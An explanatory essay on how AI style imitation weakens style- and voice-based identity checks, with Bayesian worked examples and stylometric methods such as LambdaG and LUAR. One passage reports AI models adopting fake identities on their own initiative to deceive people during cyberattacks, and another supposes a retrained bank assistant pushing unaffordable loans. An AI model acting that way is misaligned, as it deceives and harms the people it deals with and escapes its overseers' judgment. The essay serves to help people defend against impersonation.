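# Why a consistent style is weak evidence of identity once AI can copy style

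## What it means to judge identity from style

Judging identity from style means inferring who or what produced a message from its phrasing, its punctuation, the sound of the voice, or the tone of the replies. People have long done this with letters and telephone calls, and they now do it with AI systems too, usually without noticing that they are making an inference.

*Your attacker has an AI assistant too* (Hardy, 2026) gives the example of a company about to pay an overseas supplier. The invoice and supplier are real, and the amount matches the contract. Then an email from the managing director's own address changes the bank account number. It is written in his usual phrasing and mentions a real exchange from a few weeks earlier. Nobody phones him to check, and the company approves the transfer. The email had no odd greeting or stiff sentence that might have prompted a call.

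In 2025, an impostor posed as the US Secretary of State, using AI software to copy both his voice and his writing style, according to The Nightly's *AI generated voice of Marco Rubio used in alarming impersonation campaign*. The targets included at least three foreign ministers, a senator and a governor, according to a State Department cable reported by Fortune (2025). Impostors can also pose as software. Many companies now use AI agents, which are programs built on AI models that carry out tasks by themselves, and Fadilpašić (2026), in *New 'BluePhishing' scam sees criminals spoof AI agents*, reported on criminals who pose as these agents to get into corporate systems.

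### Why style counted as evidence

People had decent reasons to trust a familiar style. A person's writing habits change slowly, so last year's letters are a fair guide to this year's. Most of these habits are also unconscious. Few people could say how often they begin a sentence with "but", and an imitator is no better placed to notice than the author. Even the habits an imitator does notice take work to reproduce consistently across many messages.

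*Authorship Impersonation via LLM Prompting does not Evade Authorship Verification Methods* (Zeng and Nini, 2026) recounts a murder case that shows how hard it was to imitate another person's writing style. In 2012 Jamie Starbuck killed his wife Debbie during a cruise around the world, and for almost three years afterwards he sent emails in her name to her family and friends. He had noticed that she liked semicolons, so he added them to the emails. The forensic linguists on the case could still tell the two writers apart because he used semicolons for a different grammatical purpose than she did.

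The linguists' method belongs to stylometry, the measurement of writing habits, often to identify an author. A common task in stylometry is authorship verification, which means judging whether a named author wrote a questioned text by comparing it with texts the author is known to have written. In speaker verification, the equivalent task for sound, software checks whether a recording is of a named speaker.

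An AI system also presents a recognisable character, or persona, through its tone, stated values and habits of speech. Sandle (2026) warns in *When AI becomes ‘Sally from accounts’* that giving an AI agent a name, a job title and a personality could make it dangerously easy to trust. The warning seems right because of where a persona comes from. Debbie Starbuck's semicolons came from a lifetime of writing, but a company can give its agent a cheerful tone and a fondness for short paragraphs with a page of instructions, and anyone else can write the same page for a different agent.

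The effort needed to copy a person's style once protected it, but that effort has also shrunk. A large language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, can rewrite a text in somebody's style, usually through prompting or fine-tuning. Prompting means giving the model samples and instructions without changing the model itself. The simplest prompt Zeng and Nini tried was a single sentence telling the model to make a passage resemble a snippet of the target author's writing. In a more elaborate version, the model first listed the target's habits, such as favourite words and punctuation, and then followed the list. Fine-tuning means training the model further, here on the target's own work, which changes the numbers inside the model that determine its output. Zeng and Nini left fine-tuning out of their test because it needs more data and resources.

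AI's imitations of a person's style are not always good. The verification methods in that test mostly held up against prompted imitations by GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. But a clerk paying an invoice does not run a verification method, and an attacker who spends almost nothing on each attempt can keep trying after many failures. *Microsoft sees some new wrinkles in invoice-scam emails* (Smalley, 2026) describes a campaign of more than a million emails in which the senders posed as top executives and asked for payments of nearly $50,000. Microsoft's researchers found signs of AI help in the campaign. They also noted that AI lets attackers tailor emails to each recipient, which used to take a fraudster an afternoon of reading.

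### Four questions that a match blurs

A match is a finding that a questioned sample is similar enough to known samples to pass a set threshold. The threshold may be a number in a program or a clerk's feeling that the email sounds like the boss. In both cases it is tempting to let the match settle more than it can, because at least four different questions lie close together:

- Did this person produce it?
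- Did a human or a machine produce it?
- If a machine did, which AI model was it?
- Does that model still have the same dispositions, meaning the same tendencies to act one way or another, as when somebody last examined it?

A managing director might ask a chatbot to draft a note telling accounts to pay an invoice, read the draft, agree with it and send it. The request is still his, and the clerk who pays the invoice has done nothing wrong. If the note is in the chatbot's usual bland style, a stylometric test may well show that he did not write it. That result would be correct about the wording, but it would not help the clerk tell whether he wants the invoice paid. A literary scholar wants to know who wrote the words, whereas the clerk needs to know whether the director authorised the payment. Style is only indirect evidence of that, and AI drafting has made it weaker evidence even when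 everyone is honest.

Starbuck's emails are the opposite case. A human typed every word, but it was the wrong person, so even an accurate check for machine-written text would have cleared the emails. In other cases, the person who appears to have written a message does not exist. ABC News' *AI models used fake identities to trick humans in cyberattack* (2026) reports a UK government agency's finding that AI models from two technology companies had, on their own initiative, adopted fake identities and deceived people during cyberattacks. An invented character can be perfectly consistent from one message to the next, but that consistency at best links the messages to one another, not to a real person.

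Machines also pass for other machines. *Bots pose as AI agents, AI agents pose as humans* (Pogorelec, 2026) reported that bots disguised as AI agents made 414,210 visits to one online marketplace to try out stolen login details, while a genuine AI agent elsewhere presented itself as an ordinary desktop browser. These disguises involve web traffic rather than prose, but the confusion is the same. A site that welcomed AI agents and checked only whether visitors were human or machine would have correctly identified the bots as machines and still let them in.

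An AI assistant can also keep its persona while its underlying model or its conduct changes. Suppose a bank's customers talk to an assistant with a fixed name and a dry, patient manner. If the bank switches to a cheaper model but keeps the instructions that describe the manner, customers notice nothing because the persona is the same. Suppose instead that the bank keeps the model but trains it further on sales conversations. The name and the patience may stay the same while the assistant becomes more willing to recommend a loan that a customer cannot afford. The assistant's overseer, the person or institution responsible for judging its outputs and conduct, would care much more about the loan than about the manner. A new manner doesn't prove that the model is new either, because the bank could rewrite the instructions and have the same model greet customers in rhyme.

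### Strangers and imitators

What a published accuracy figure means depends on whether anyone in the test was imitating another person's style. Suppose a firm tests an authorship verification program on emails from a hundred employees, and the program hardly ever mistakes one employee for another. That is a real achievement, but the employees were all writing as themselves. When the program compared Anna's known emails with a message from Boris, Boris was not trying to sound like Anna.

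A sample's source is the person or AI system that produced it. Boris is a zero-effort impostor, meaning that he is not the claimed source and makes no attempt to imitate it. The false match rate is the share of samples from zero-effort impostors that a test wrongly accepts, and most published accuracy figures rest on comparisons with such samples. An imitator, by contrast, has read Anna's emails and tries to get the program to accept an imitation as hers. The imitation success rate is the share of deliberate imitations that a test accepts as genuine. It can't be calculated from the false match rate, so measuring it requires collecting imitations.

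Engineers who write rules for biometric login, where a face or fingerprint replaces a password, have long treated chance matches and deliberate forgeries separately. *Authenticator and Verifier Requirements*, from the US standards agency NIST, sets a false match rate of one in 10,000 or better for zero-effort attempts, in which a stranger does not try to imitate the user. NIST covers forged samples in a separate test, for which it recommends an acceptance rate below 7 percent. A system could meet both limits and still accept forgeries several hundred times as often as it accepts strangers. NIST does not allow voice comparison for biometric login, so it sets no limit for voices.

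Imitations can also be easier to reject than ordinary texts by other people. Zeng and Nini found this for some methods when they tested prompted imitations, partly because the model used a more varied vocabulary than human writers do, so its prose didn't resemble that of the target or anyone else in the data. A method with a low false match rate on ordinary texts may therefore perform well or badly against imitations.

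### What a signal is worth once others can copy it

Don Fallis, a philosopher at Northeastern University, gives the general principle in *The Epistemic Threat of Deepfakes* (2020). He uses the philosopher Brian Skyrms's account of information to analyse the harm done by deepfakes, which are realistic recordings fabricated with machine learning. On this account, a signal carries the information that something is true only if the signal is more likely when it is true than when it is false, and the amount of information depends on how much more likely. A video of a politician taking a bribe used to be good evidence because such videos rarely existed without a bribe. Axios' *Philosophers tackle deepfakes* (2019) adds that people trusted recordings partly because faking them was slow and expensive.

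*Deepfakes, Shallow Epistemic Graves* (Atencia-Linares and Artiga, 2022) explains Fallis's view with an example about snakes. Coral snakes are venomous and have bright stripes, and some harmless milk snakes have nearly the same stripes. As milk snakes multiply, stripes become a poorer sign of venom, even though the coral snakes haven't changed. Likewise, a managing director may write exactly as he did ten years ago, but a matching style is now weaker evidence that he wrote a message, because other people can use AI to copy his style.

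The worth of a signal also depends on who receives it. Someone who cannot tell a copy from an original gets the same information from both. Some of Debbie Starbuck's relatives thought the semicolons in the emails looked like her, but the linguists took them as evidence that she had not written the emails.

Regina Rini is concerned with what happens after people learn all this. In *Deepfakes and the Epistemic Backstop*, Rini (2020) argues that recordings have served as a backstop for testimony because they correct false statements after the fact, and the chance that one exists makes speakers more careful. In 2018 a reporter accused Junichi Fukuda, a senior official in Japan's Finance Ministry, of sexual harassment. He denied it, and she released a recording. Fukuda said the voice perhaps sounded like his, but he could not tell because he only ever heard his own voice through his body. The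 public was not convinced, and he soon resigned. Rini expects such denials to become believable. After enough public disputes over whether a recording is fake, people would treat recordings as another form of testimony, only as reliable as the reputation of whoever made them. On this view, fakes that fool people do less damage than the loss of genuine matches as evidence against people who really did speak.

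The fear carries over to writing only in part. People treat film as a direct view of an event, but nobody ever treated an email as a direct view of its author, so written style has less trust to lose. Rini's point about corroboration does apply fully to writing. If someone doubted a recording, a second one that agreed with it used to be strong support, but a machine that can make one can readily make the other. In *A fake CEO, then a fake lawyer*, Heaton (2026) describes a fraud alleged by US prosecutors that follows this pattern. Prosecutors say a call in the voice of a company's chief executive about a confidential deal was followed by a call from a supposed lawyer with the bank details. The two familiar-sounding callers seemed to corroborate each other, but if the charges are true, both calls were part of the same fraud. The prosecutors put the takings at about $129 million, and none of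 the three people they charged has been convicted on these charges.

Other philosophers think the alarm is overdone. Habgood-Coote (2023), in *Deepfakes and the epistemic apocalypse*, objects that trust in recordings never rested on the recordings alone. Photographers have always been able to doctor photographs, but newspaper readers went on trusting them because newsrooms consider doctoring unprofessional and editors punish it. On this account, people rely on a social practice with norms, and deepfakes are one more way of breaking those norms. Habgood-Coote adds that Fallis describes only a change of degree, which hardly amounts to losing touch with reality. This is persuasive as history but less comforting for a clerk who gets a call from a fraudster. The fraudster belongs to no profession that could expel him, and the clerk has only the sound of the call to go on until somebody checks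 the number.

Atencia-Linares and Artiga accept Fallis's claim that information is lost but deny that the loss is a serious threat. Biologists have found several mechanisms that keep animal signals mostly honest even though mimics exist. Sender and receiver may want the same outcome, as a hungry nestling and its parent do. A signal may be physically hard to fake, or take more resources to fake than to send honestly, and the group may punish cheats. Atencia-Linares and Artiga argue that photography has some of each of these protections. In 2022 they could still say that a convincing deepfake required special hardware, editing skill, considerable time and many recordings. They also acknowledged that the protection could fail if technology made honest and dishonest signals equally easy to produce. That condition is now close to met for writing in a borrowed style, whether or not it is for video.

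They also argue that, however hard a signal is to fake, whether it is worth trusting depends on how much harm each kind of mistake would do. If most fakes are videos of cats doing funny things, people can believe all of them and come to little harm. Similarly, pollinators can visit many flowers that have no pollen, but if a few of the false flowers are carnivorous, the insects may do better to avoid that kind of flower altogether. When a message sounds like a colleague, a reader can sensibly take the style at face value if it proposes lunch but not if it supplies a new account number, even if just as many impostors write about lunch as about money.

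## How to work out what a match is worth

Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating a belief on new evidence, gives the amount by which a match should change someone's confidence. In terms of odds it is a single multiplication:

odds after the match = odds before the match × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of a match if the claimed source is genuine, divided by its probability if not. Suppose a clerk gets a call in the managing director's voice asking her to pay a new account, and software finds that the voice matches his. If four in five such requests are genuine, the odds that this one is genuine start at 4 to 1. If a match is 100 times as probable from the director as from anybody else who might be calling, the odds rise to 400 to 1. If it is equally probable from either, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the odds stay at 4 to 1.

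A likelihood ratio of 100 multiplies the odds by 100, so if the odds that the director made the call started at 1 to 1,000, they would rise only to 1 to 10. Taking the ratio to mean that the director is 100 times as likely to have made the call as not is a mistake lawyers call the prosecutor's fallacy. The Forensic Science Regulator's *Forensic science activities* (2026), the official guidance for England and Wales, includes a warning against it that experts can copy into their reports.

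Wang, Kinnunen and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting and Improving Scoring Fusion for Spoofing-aware Speaker Verification*, set the odds a voice check needs by comparing the harm from its two possible mistakes. A system should accept a voice only if the odds that it is genuine exceed the harm of accepting an impostor divided by the harm of turning away the real speaker. If losing the payment would be 200 times as bad as delaying a genuine one, the clerk needs odds above 200 to 1. If she starts from odds of 4 to 1, she needs a likelihood ratio above 50.

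### Adding imitators to the ratio

The top of the ratio is the true match rate, t, the share of genuine samples that the test accepts. The bottom must account for both callers who imitate the director and callers who are neither the director nor imitating him. Let f be the false match rate, s the imitation success rate, and c the share of non-genuine cases that are imitations.

Take 1,000 calls that did not come from the director, and let c be 0.1. Then 100 of the callers are imitating him and 900 are speaking in their own voices. If f is 0.0001, the test accepts on average 0.09 of the 900. If s is 0.562, it accepts about 56 of the 100. So about 56 of the 1,000 calls match, and nearly all of those are imitations. In symbols, the probability of a match from someone else is (1 − c) f + c s, which gives

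LR = t / ((1 − c) f + c s)

Wang and colleagues derive the same denominator for a single score that guards against both strangers and synthetic speech.

The values of f and s in this example come from a voice-cloning experiment in *Vulnerabilities of Audio-Based Biometric Authentication Systems Against Deepfake Speech Synthesis* (Hong, Jiang and colleagues, 2026). A speaker verification system set to accept one stranger in 10,000 accepted 56.2 percent of the voices cloned by one program and 82.7 percent of those cloned by another. The values of t and c are assumptions, though a t of 0.95 fits NIST's recommendation that biometric logins wrongly reject less than 5 percent of genuine attempts. The table shows how the likelihood ratio of a match changes as imitators become more common.

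| Share of non-genuine cases that are imitations (c) | LR if s = 0.562 | LR if s = 0.827 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9,500 | 9,500 |
| 0.001 | 1,435 | 1,025 |
| 0.01 | 166 | 114 |
| 0.1 | 17 | 11 |
| 1 | 1.7 | 1.15 |

With no imitators, a match raises the clerk's odds from 4 to 1 to 38,000 to 1. If everyone who might be posing as the director has a clone of his voice, and s is 0.562, a match raises her odds to just under 7 to 1. Her confidence rises from 80 to 87 percent, which is far too little to justify the payment.

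The term (1 − c) f cannot be less than zero, so the likelihood ratio can never exceed t / (c s), however small f is. At c = 0.01 and s = 0.562, that ceiling is 169. The test in the table already reaches 166, so making it a hundred times better at rejecting strangers would add only 3. Even one imitation in about every 5,600 non-genuine cases would halve the ratio from the 9,500 it reaches without imitation.

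The worth of a DNA match is limited in a similar way. Balding (2010), in *Interpretation of DNA Evidence*, told a conference of speaker-recognition researchers that a DNA match can come from a laboratory error as well as from coincidence. If errors are much more common than coincidences, the probability of a coincidence hardly matters. For example, if a laboratory's mix-ups produce a false match once in 1,000 cases, a match on a one-in-a-million profile is worth a little under 1,000. Unlike laboratory errors, voice cloning can become more common because people trust the evidence, since fraudsters have a strong reason to use it once they learn that a bank trusts voices.

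### What a failed match is worth

Imitators reduce the value of a failed match much less than that of a successful one. The likelihood ratio for a failed match is the share of genuine samples that the test rejects, 1 − t, divided by the share of non-genuine samples that it rejects. With no imitators, the ratio is 0.05 / 0.9999, or 20 to 1 against the claimed source. If all the impostors are imitators (c = 1), the ratio is 0.05 / 0.438, or about 9 to 1 against, when s is 0.562, and about 3.5 to 1 against when s is 0.827.

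A failed match is still useful evidence when voices can be cloned, because even a good clone fails more often than the real speaker does. For the clerk, a failed match that counts 9 to 1 against the director would turn odds of 4 to 1 in his favour into odds of about 2 to 1 against him. So if imitators are common, she learns much more when the software rejects a voice than when it accepts one, and a firm that records only the matches discards its more useful results. SWGDAM (2025), a US working group on DNA analysis methods, requires laboratories to report the ratio whichever side it favours, unless the result excludes the person altogether.

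All this assumes that the genuine source still sounds or writes the way they did in the known samples. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) stress in *The Voiceprint Fallacy* that one person's voice varies with health, mood, speaking style and recording equipment, so a difference cannot by itself rule a speaker out. Kato (2026), in *A Geometry-Limited Identification Floor and Its Consequences for Voice-Clone Attribution*, cites an experiment by Yamamoto and colleagues that shows how large the effect can be. Ten voice actors, none of them imitating another speaker, read the same text in five character styles, and the researchers measured the error rate at the threshold where false matches and false rejections are equally common. Within one style the rate was 2.6 percent, which makes a failed match worth about 37 to 1 against the claimed speaker. Across styles it was 25.1 percent, which reduces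 that to only 3 to 1.

In an extreme case, a match can be evidence against the claimed identity. Suppose throat surgery has changed the director's voice so much that only half of his calls match the old recordings, while clones made from those recordings still match 56.2 percent of the time. If every impostor uses such a clone, a match is slight evidence against the director (0.5 / 0.562, or 0.89) and a failed match is slight evidence for him (0.5 / 0.438, or 1.14), because the clones match his old voice more often than he does. Before treating a failed match as a warning, it helps to know how old the known samples are and whether anything has happened to the source since.

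### Why repeated matches do not multiply

A clerk who finds one match too weak might ask for ten. She can multiply their likelihood ratios only if the matches are independent, meaning that a clone which passes the first test is no more likely than any other clone to pass the second. Ten clips from one program, trained on one set of recordings, are very unlikely to meet that condition. If they did, ten matches with a likelihood ratio of 1.69 each would together be worth 1.69^10, or about 190, well above the 50 she needs.

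Suppose instead that a clone which passes once passes every time. The probability that an imitator produces ten matches is then 0.562, the same as for one match. If the real director also either passes every test or fails every test, say because he has a cold that day, ten matches are worth 1.7, the same as one. If his failures are random, he passes all ten tests only 60 percent of the time, and ten matches are worth 0.60 / 0.562, or about 1.07. Under a milder assumption, a clone which has passed once passes each later test nine times in ten. If the director's failures are random, ten matches are then worth about 2.7, so she has learned almost nothing from the nine extra tests.

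With a success rate of 56.2 percent, each clone might pass a little more than half of its tests, or a little more than half of the clones might pass all of theirs. Kato's results give some reason to expect failures to cluster. In tests with recordings of 1,168 Japanese voice actors, one program's clones scored too low to match their targets about a third of the time. Kato attributes these misses to a systematic difference between real and synthetic speech. Such a difference will probably affect the next clip from the same program too. The Forensic Science Regulator gives experts a general warning against combining related observations as if they were independent, which it calls "double-counting."

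An imitator also benefits from repetition, to the extent that a clone's failures are random. Someone with the software can make three clips in private and send only one that passes. If each clip has an independent 56.2 percent chance of passing, at least one of the three will pass 92 percent of the time, and a match is then worth about 1.04.

Limits on retries help only against attackers who have to practise on the real system. NIST allows five failed biometric login attempts in a row before a delay, or ten if the system has a working check for forgeries. Even if each forgery had only a 7 percent chance of success, the upper limit that NIST recommends, at least one of ten independent attempts would succeed about half the time.

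### How common imitators are likely to be

We can reason about c, though no table lists it. The stakes matter most, since a large payment attracts far more imitators than a trivial request. An imitator also needs samples. A chief executive who gives recorded talks has already supplied them, but a junior employee may have left only a few voicemails, so the likely imitators are limited to people who have those recordings.

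Time and money now do little to prevent voice copying. Hong and colleagues list one free program that needs 30 seconds to two minutes of speech and about ten minutes of training. One commercial service costs about 73 cents per voice, though another costs about $645.

The value of c also depends on what other checks are used. Suppose a bank asks for a customer's phone, a PIN and a voice match. Some of the wrong people who reach the voice check will be relatives who have borrowed the phone, know the PIN and speak in their own voices. If the voice alone opens the account, a thief who speaks normally has only one chance in 10,000 of getting in, so almost every thief who tries will use a voice clone. c is therefore highest where a decision rests on style alone, which is also where people most need the match to be good evidence.

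In a dispute over which of six employees wrote an anonymous complaint, by contrast, the author was trying not to be recognised. Unless somebody wanted to frame a colleague, c is close to zero, so the ordinary false match rate is about right.

Past cases can help to estimate c, but they tend to give too low a figure. Suppose a company has uncovered 50 frauds, and in 5 of them the fraudster imitated an employee's voice. That suggests c is 0.1. But if the voice check accepted 56.2 percent of imitations and nobody discovered those, the 5 known cases imply about 11 attempts. Then c is about 0.2, and the value of a match falls from 17 to about 8. If easy imitation also leads more people to attempt fraud, the clerk can no longer start from odds of 4 to 1.

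### Choosing the alternative and reporting the result

Forensic scientists have long experience with the question about c, which is what alternative to compare against. In the method Yang and colleagues recommend, an examiner of voice recordings compares the proposition that the known speaker made the questioned recording with the proposition that someone else from a relevant population made it. The choice of population matters because a shared feature is weak evidence if it is common in that population. If every suspect comes from Leeds, a Leeds accent does not help to pick one out, although it would seem like strong evidence in a comparison with all speakers of English. The idea is older than modern speaker recognition. In a classified 1944 report, researchers at Bell Laboratories suggested collecting figures on how often each vocal feature occurred among relevant speakers.

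A population of ordinary speakers leaves out anyone with a cloning program, which can be a serious omission. Balding argued in a talk that the alternative logically includes every hypothesis other than the prosecution's, and that a few close lookalikes can matter more than many strangers. In his example, a suspect's brother has a 1 in 100 chance of sharing the DNA profile, and an unrelated man has a 1 in a million chance. If the other evidence points equally to all of them, two brothers cast as much doubt on the case as 20,000 unrelated men. Imitators are like brothers in this respect, since there may be very few of them, but each is thousands of times as likely to match as a stranger.

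Balding added that scientists have to leave out some alternatives as too implausible, such as "a spirit capable of perfect mimicry". That was a safe example in 2010, but an imperfect AI mimic now costs as little as 73 cents.

The Forensic Science Regulator asks experts to compare propositions in mutually exclusive pairs. If a suspect offers no account, the expert may have to use a plain denial, such as "he did not make the call", as the alternative. The Regulator notes that this may tend to maximise the likelihood ratio, and requires the expert to state the limitation. The Regulator also advises experts who have no alternative not to call their findings "consistent with" the prosecution's account, because the findings may be just as consistent with another one. For example, a matching voice is consistent with both a call from the director and a call that used a clone of his voice.

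One remedy is to split the denial into its parts. *MOZAIC* (2026), a benchmark for detecting fake audio and video, does this by offering four answers to its questions about voices: a real recording of the same person, a real recording of a different person, a fake of the same person, or a fake of a different person.

An expert could likewise report two ratios for the clerk's call. The match is worth t / f, or 9,500, against a stranger and t / s, or 1.7, against a cloned voice. The expert would still supply the ratios and the court would supply the odds, as usual. Wang and colleagues point out that a single combined score doesn't allow this division, because calculating it requires choosing a value for c first.

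Multiplying the two ratios can give the wrong answer. Wang and colleagues give the example of a recording that has a 30 percent chance of being the real speaker, a 65 percent chance of being another person and a 5 percent chance of being a fake. A common method adds the logarithms of the two ratios, which is the same as multiplying them. With a corresponding threshold, this method accepts the recording because the strong evidence against a fake makes up for the weak evidence against another person, even though there is a 70 percent chance that the recording is not the real speaker.

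Courts often hear the result in words. On the scale that the Forensic Science Regulator suggests, when c is 0, the match in the table would be "very much more probable" if the director made the call. That becomes "much more probable" when c is 0.01 and "more probable" when c is 0.1. When c is 1, the ratio falls in the band from 1 to 3, where the expert should say that the observations do not help to decide between the two propositions. The regulator considers a ratio above 1,000 unlikely for a single observation unless the expert has a relevant, high-quality data set. The recordings of strangers behind the figure of 9,500 would not meet that condition in a case about cloning.

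### Whether guesses are good enough

Both c and s are uncertain. The success rate, s, depends on the test and the method of imitation. A third cloning program in the experiment by Hong and colleagues got only 43.1 percent of its clips accepted, and the verification methods that Zeng and Nini tried on writing rejected most prompted imitations. The clerk has little more than common sense to help her estimate c, so she shouldn't claim that the match is worth exactly 166. But she should still include an estimate of c, because leaving it out amounts to setting it at zero, which is also a guess and the one that makes the match look strongest.

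Some conclusions hold for almost any reasonable guess. If at least one in ten non-genuine cases is an imitation, and at least 43.1 percent of imitations pass, a match cannot be worth more than about 22, even if the test never wrongly matches writers who aren't imitating. Raising the true match rate, t, from 0.95 to 1 adds only about 5 percent to that limit. If all the impostors are imitators, a match is worth only about 14 even when the test accepts just 7 percent of imitations.

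It also helps to work backwards from the ratio a decision requires. With s at 0.562, a match is worth 1,000 only if fewer than about one in 660 non-genuine cases is an imitation. For a match to be worth the 50 the clerk needs, that share must be below about one in 30. She may not know whether the true share is a fifth or four fifths, but for a phone call asking to change a bank account number, she can be fairly sure it is more than one in 30.

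The objection is stronger where imitation is possible but rare. A historian who finds an unsigned letter in a politician's style might put the chance of a deliberate forgery, if the politician did not write it, at one in 100 or one in 1,000. On the figures in the table, the match would be worth 166 at the first estimate and 1,435 at the second. The historian might reasonably attribute the letter to the politician at the higher value but hold back at the lower one, so more research on who could have forged it and why would be useful. The clerk does not need to do such research, because she would refuse to pay on the strength of the voice at every plausible value of c.

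## How to compare a text with an author's known writing

The procedure is easiest to follow in a case with two possible authors, plenty of writing by both, and no imitation. The Federalist Papers are close to such a case. Alexander Hamilton, James Madison and John Jay published these essays anonymously in 1787 and 1788 to persuade New York to ratify the US Constitution. Of the 77 that appeared in newspapers, 12 were long disputed, with Hamilton and Madison as the possible authors. Mosteller and Wallace (1963), in *Inference in an Authorship Problem*, tried to settle the dispute by counting words.

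An earlier count of sentence lengths had not helped tell the two men apart, since Hamilton averaged 34.55 words a sentence and Madison 34.59. The word "upon" distinguished them much better. Hamilton used it about three times in every 1,000 words, and Madison about once in every 6,000. If each man used the word at random at his usual rate, a 2,000-word essay by Madison would be about 290 times as likely to contain no "upon" as one by Hamilton.

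That figure is too high, because an author may use a word five times in one essay and not at all in the next. Mosteller and Wallace calculated the odds both with a fixed rate for each author and with a rate that varied between essays. For one essay by Hamilton, assuming a fixed rate made the odds about 22,000 times larger. The more cautious calculation, with varying rates, still favoured Madison for all 12 disputed essays, by at least 210 to 1.

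They preferred function words, such as "by", "of" and "to", which a writer needs on any subject. They avoided words like "war", which is common in an essay on the army and rare in one on voting, whoever wrote it.

They also tested their choices on fresh text. In a simpler version of the analysis, they used about half of the essays of known authorship to choose and weight 20 words. On those essays, the two authors' scores were 6.9 standard deviations apart. On the other half, the gap shrank to 4.5. "Upon" did as well as before, but the separation produced by a group of more meaningful words, including "innovation" and "vigor", fell from 2.7 to 0.9. Anyone who searches through enough words will find some that separate two authors by luck, so a method tends to look better on the texts used to build it than on new ones.

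### Preparing the texts

Suppose a firm wants to know whether Anna wrote an unsigned complaint. An analyst needs some of Anna's known writing and some writing by other people, all of the same kind as the complaint. People write differently in chats, emails and reports, and these differences can easily be larger than those between two authors. *Grammar as a behavioral biometric* (Nini, Halvani and colleagues, 2024) cites an earlier test by Halvani in which a leading method judged 92 percent of cases correctly in a set of chat logs when the comparison texts were also chat logs. Accuracy fell to 74 percent when the comparison texts were blogs, and to 54 percent when they were business emails or academic articles, which is barely above the 50 percent expected from guessing.

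Next, the analyst masks the topic. One program for this, POSNoise, replaces most nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs with labels for their parts of speech, and keeps the function words and punctuation. "The manager ignored my complaint about the heating" becomes roughly "the NOUN VERB my NOUN about the NOUN".

The analyst can then count function words, punctuation marks, and short sequences of characters or words. Short sequences are useful because they capture grammatical patterns without anyone having to define them. For example, the four-character sequence "f th" appears in "of the" and "if the". Nini and colleagues point out that in unmasked text it also appears in "grief therapy". If Anna often writes about grief therapy and the complaint mentions it too, a program analyzing the unmasked text may count a shared subject as a shared style.

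Nini and colleagues also offer a theory of why grammar should differ between people. Speakers store frequently used word sequences as single units, which they produce without thinking. One academic habitually writes "it is known that", and another "it is well established that". Each person has heard and repeated different things, so each has a different stock of these units. The theory predicts that no two people share exactly the same grammar, but it does not predict how much text an analyst would need to tell them apart.

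### Turning the texts into a score

The impostors method, which Moshe Koppel and Yaron Winter introduced in 2014, is based on the idea that similarity means little by itself. The complaint will resemble Anna's emails to some extent because both are in office English, so the analyst also compares the complaint with texts by other people. These people are called impostors, though they are not trying to sound like Anna.

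The program picks a random subset of the measured habits and checks whether the complaint is closer to Anna's writing than to the impostors' writing. It then repeats the comparison with other random subsets. If Anna's writing is closest nearly every time, the resemblance is more likely to be real, but if it is closest only when the subset includes semicolons, the resemblance is probably a coincidence. In the version that Zeng and Nini used, the program favours impostors who write most like the known author, which makes the test harder to pass. It ran 25 rounds with 100 impostors and 300 features, and scored each round by the known author's rank.

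LambdaG, the method that Nini and colleagues propose, uses probabilities. The analyst masks the texts and builds a grammar model of Anna, which is a statistical model giving the probability of each next word, label or punctuation mark after the ones before it in the sentence. The analyst then draws 100 random samples from other people's writing, each with as many sentences as Anna's, and builds a model from each. These stand for the reference population. Every word or mark in the complaint gets a score:

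score = average of log (probability under Anna's model / probability under a reference model)

The average is over the 100 reference models, and the analyst then adds up the scores for the whole complaint. Suppose the complaint has "upon" after a verb. If Anna's model gives "upon" a probability of 3 percent there and every reference model gives it 0.5 percent, the ratio is 6 and the score is about 1.8. A word that Anna uses less often than other people in a given position gets a negative score. A phrase that everybody uses scores close to zero, even if Anna uses it constantly. The analyst can also highlight the words that contributed most, which helps explain to a court why two texts match.

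LUAR, short for Learning Universal Authorship Representations, is a neural network that converts a text into an embedding, which is a list of numbers. Its developers trained it on posts by a very large number of Reddit users so that posts by the same person received similar lists and posts by different people received different ones. To compare two new texts, an analyst runs both through the network and measures the distance between their lists. The analyst doesn't have to choose which writing habits to count, but can't easily tell which ones produced the result.

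LUAR also doesn't mask the topic. *Can Authorship Representation Learning Capture Stylistic Features?* (2023) explains that training on many different authors should push the network towards style, which stays with a writer, and away from topic, which changes. It adds that separating the two completely may be impossible. Tests by Nini and colleagues partly support this. On newspaper articles, LUAR was right 81 percent of the time when they further trained and tested it on the original text, and 58 percent when they used masked text for both. Some of that drop may be because LUAR was originally trained only on unmasked text. But on forum posts chosen so that an author's known and questioned texts were about different subjects, LUAR was right 61 percent of the time with the original text and 68 percent with masked text.

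### Turning the score into a likelihood ratio

A LambdaG score overstates the evidence if it is read as the logarithm of a likelihood ratio. It adds up the scores for individual words as if each were separate evidence, but one habit of Anna's may affect dozens of words. The analyst therefore calibrates the score by running the method on many pairs of texts already known to share an author or not, then using logistic regression to find the conversion that best fits the results. A raw score of 12 might become a log ratio of 2, or a likelihood ratio of about 7.

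Forensic scientists check the outcome with a penalty that grows when a method strongly supports the wrong answer. A method that always reports a ratio of 1, which favors neither answer, gets a penalty of 1. On emails from the energy company Enron, LambdaG's raw scores mostly favored the right answer, but their penalty was 3.6, well above 1. Calibration reduced it to 0.43. On academic papers, calibration reduced the penalty from 18 to 0.89, so the calibrated ratios for those papers were safe to use but carried very little information.

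When Nini and colleagues tested LambdaG on 12 collections of texts, it had the best or second-best accuracy on 11. Its accuracy ranged from 71 percent on news articles, perhaps because editors had rewritten them, to 96 percent on chat logs. On the Enron emails, it accepted 42 of 48 same-author cases and 3 of 48 different-author cases. Dividing the true match rate of 87.5 percent by the false match rate of 6.25 percent gives a likelihood ratio of 14 for a match. With only three false matches, the ratio could easily be half or twice that. A match in writing is often fairly weak evidence even when no one is imitating the author, since these ratios are far below the 9,500 that a voice match was worth in the earlier example without imitators.

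### How to read a benchmark

In *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?*, Gupta and Ishihara (2026) benchmarked LUAR on Amazon reviews by 2,144 people, each review about 700 words long. They made 2,144 same-author pairs and 2,144 different-author pairs. No author had two reviews in the same product category, so a same-author pair could not match merely because both reviews were about headphones. They repeated the draw ten times and averaged the results.

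Cosine distance depends on the angle between two embeddings. It is 0 if they point in the same direction and 1 if they are at right angles. The mean cosine distance was 0.197 for same-author pairs and 0.371 for different-author pairs. The threshold that best separated the two groups was 0.265, so a pair closer than that counts as a match.

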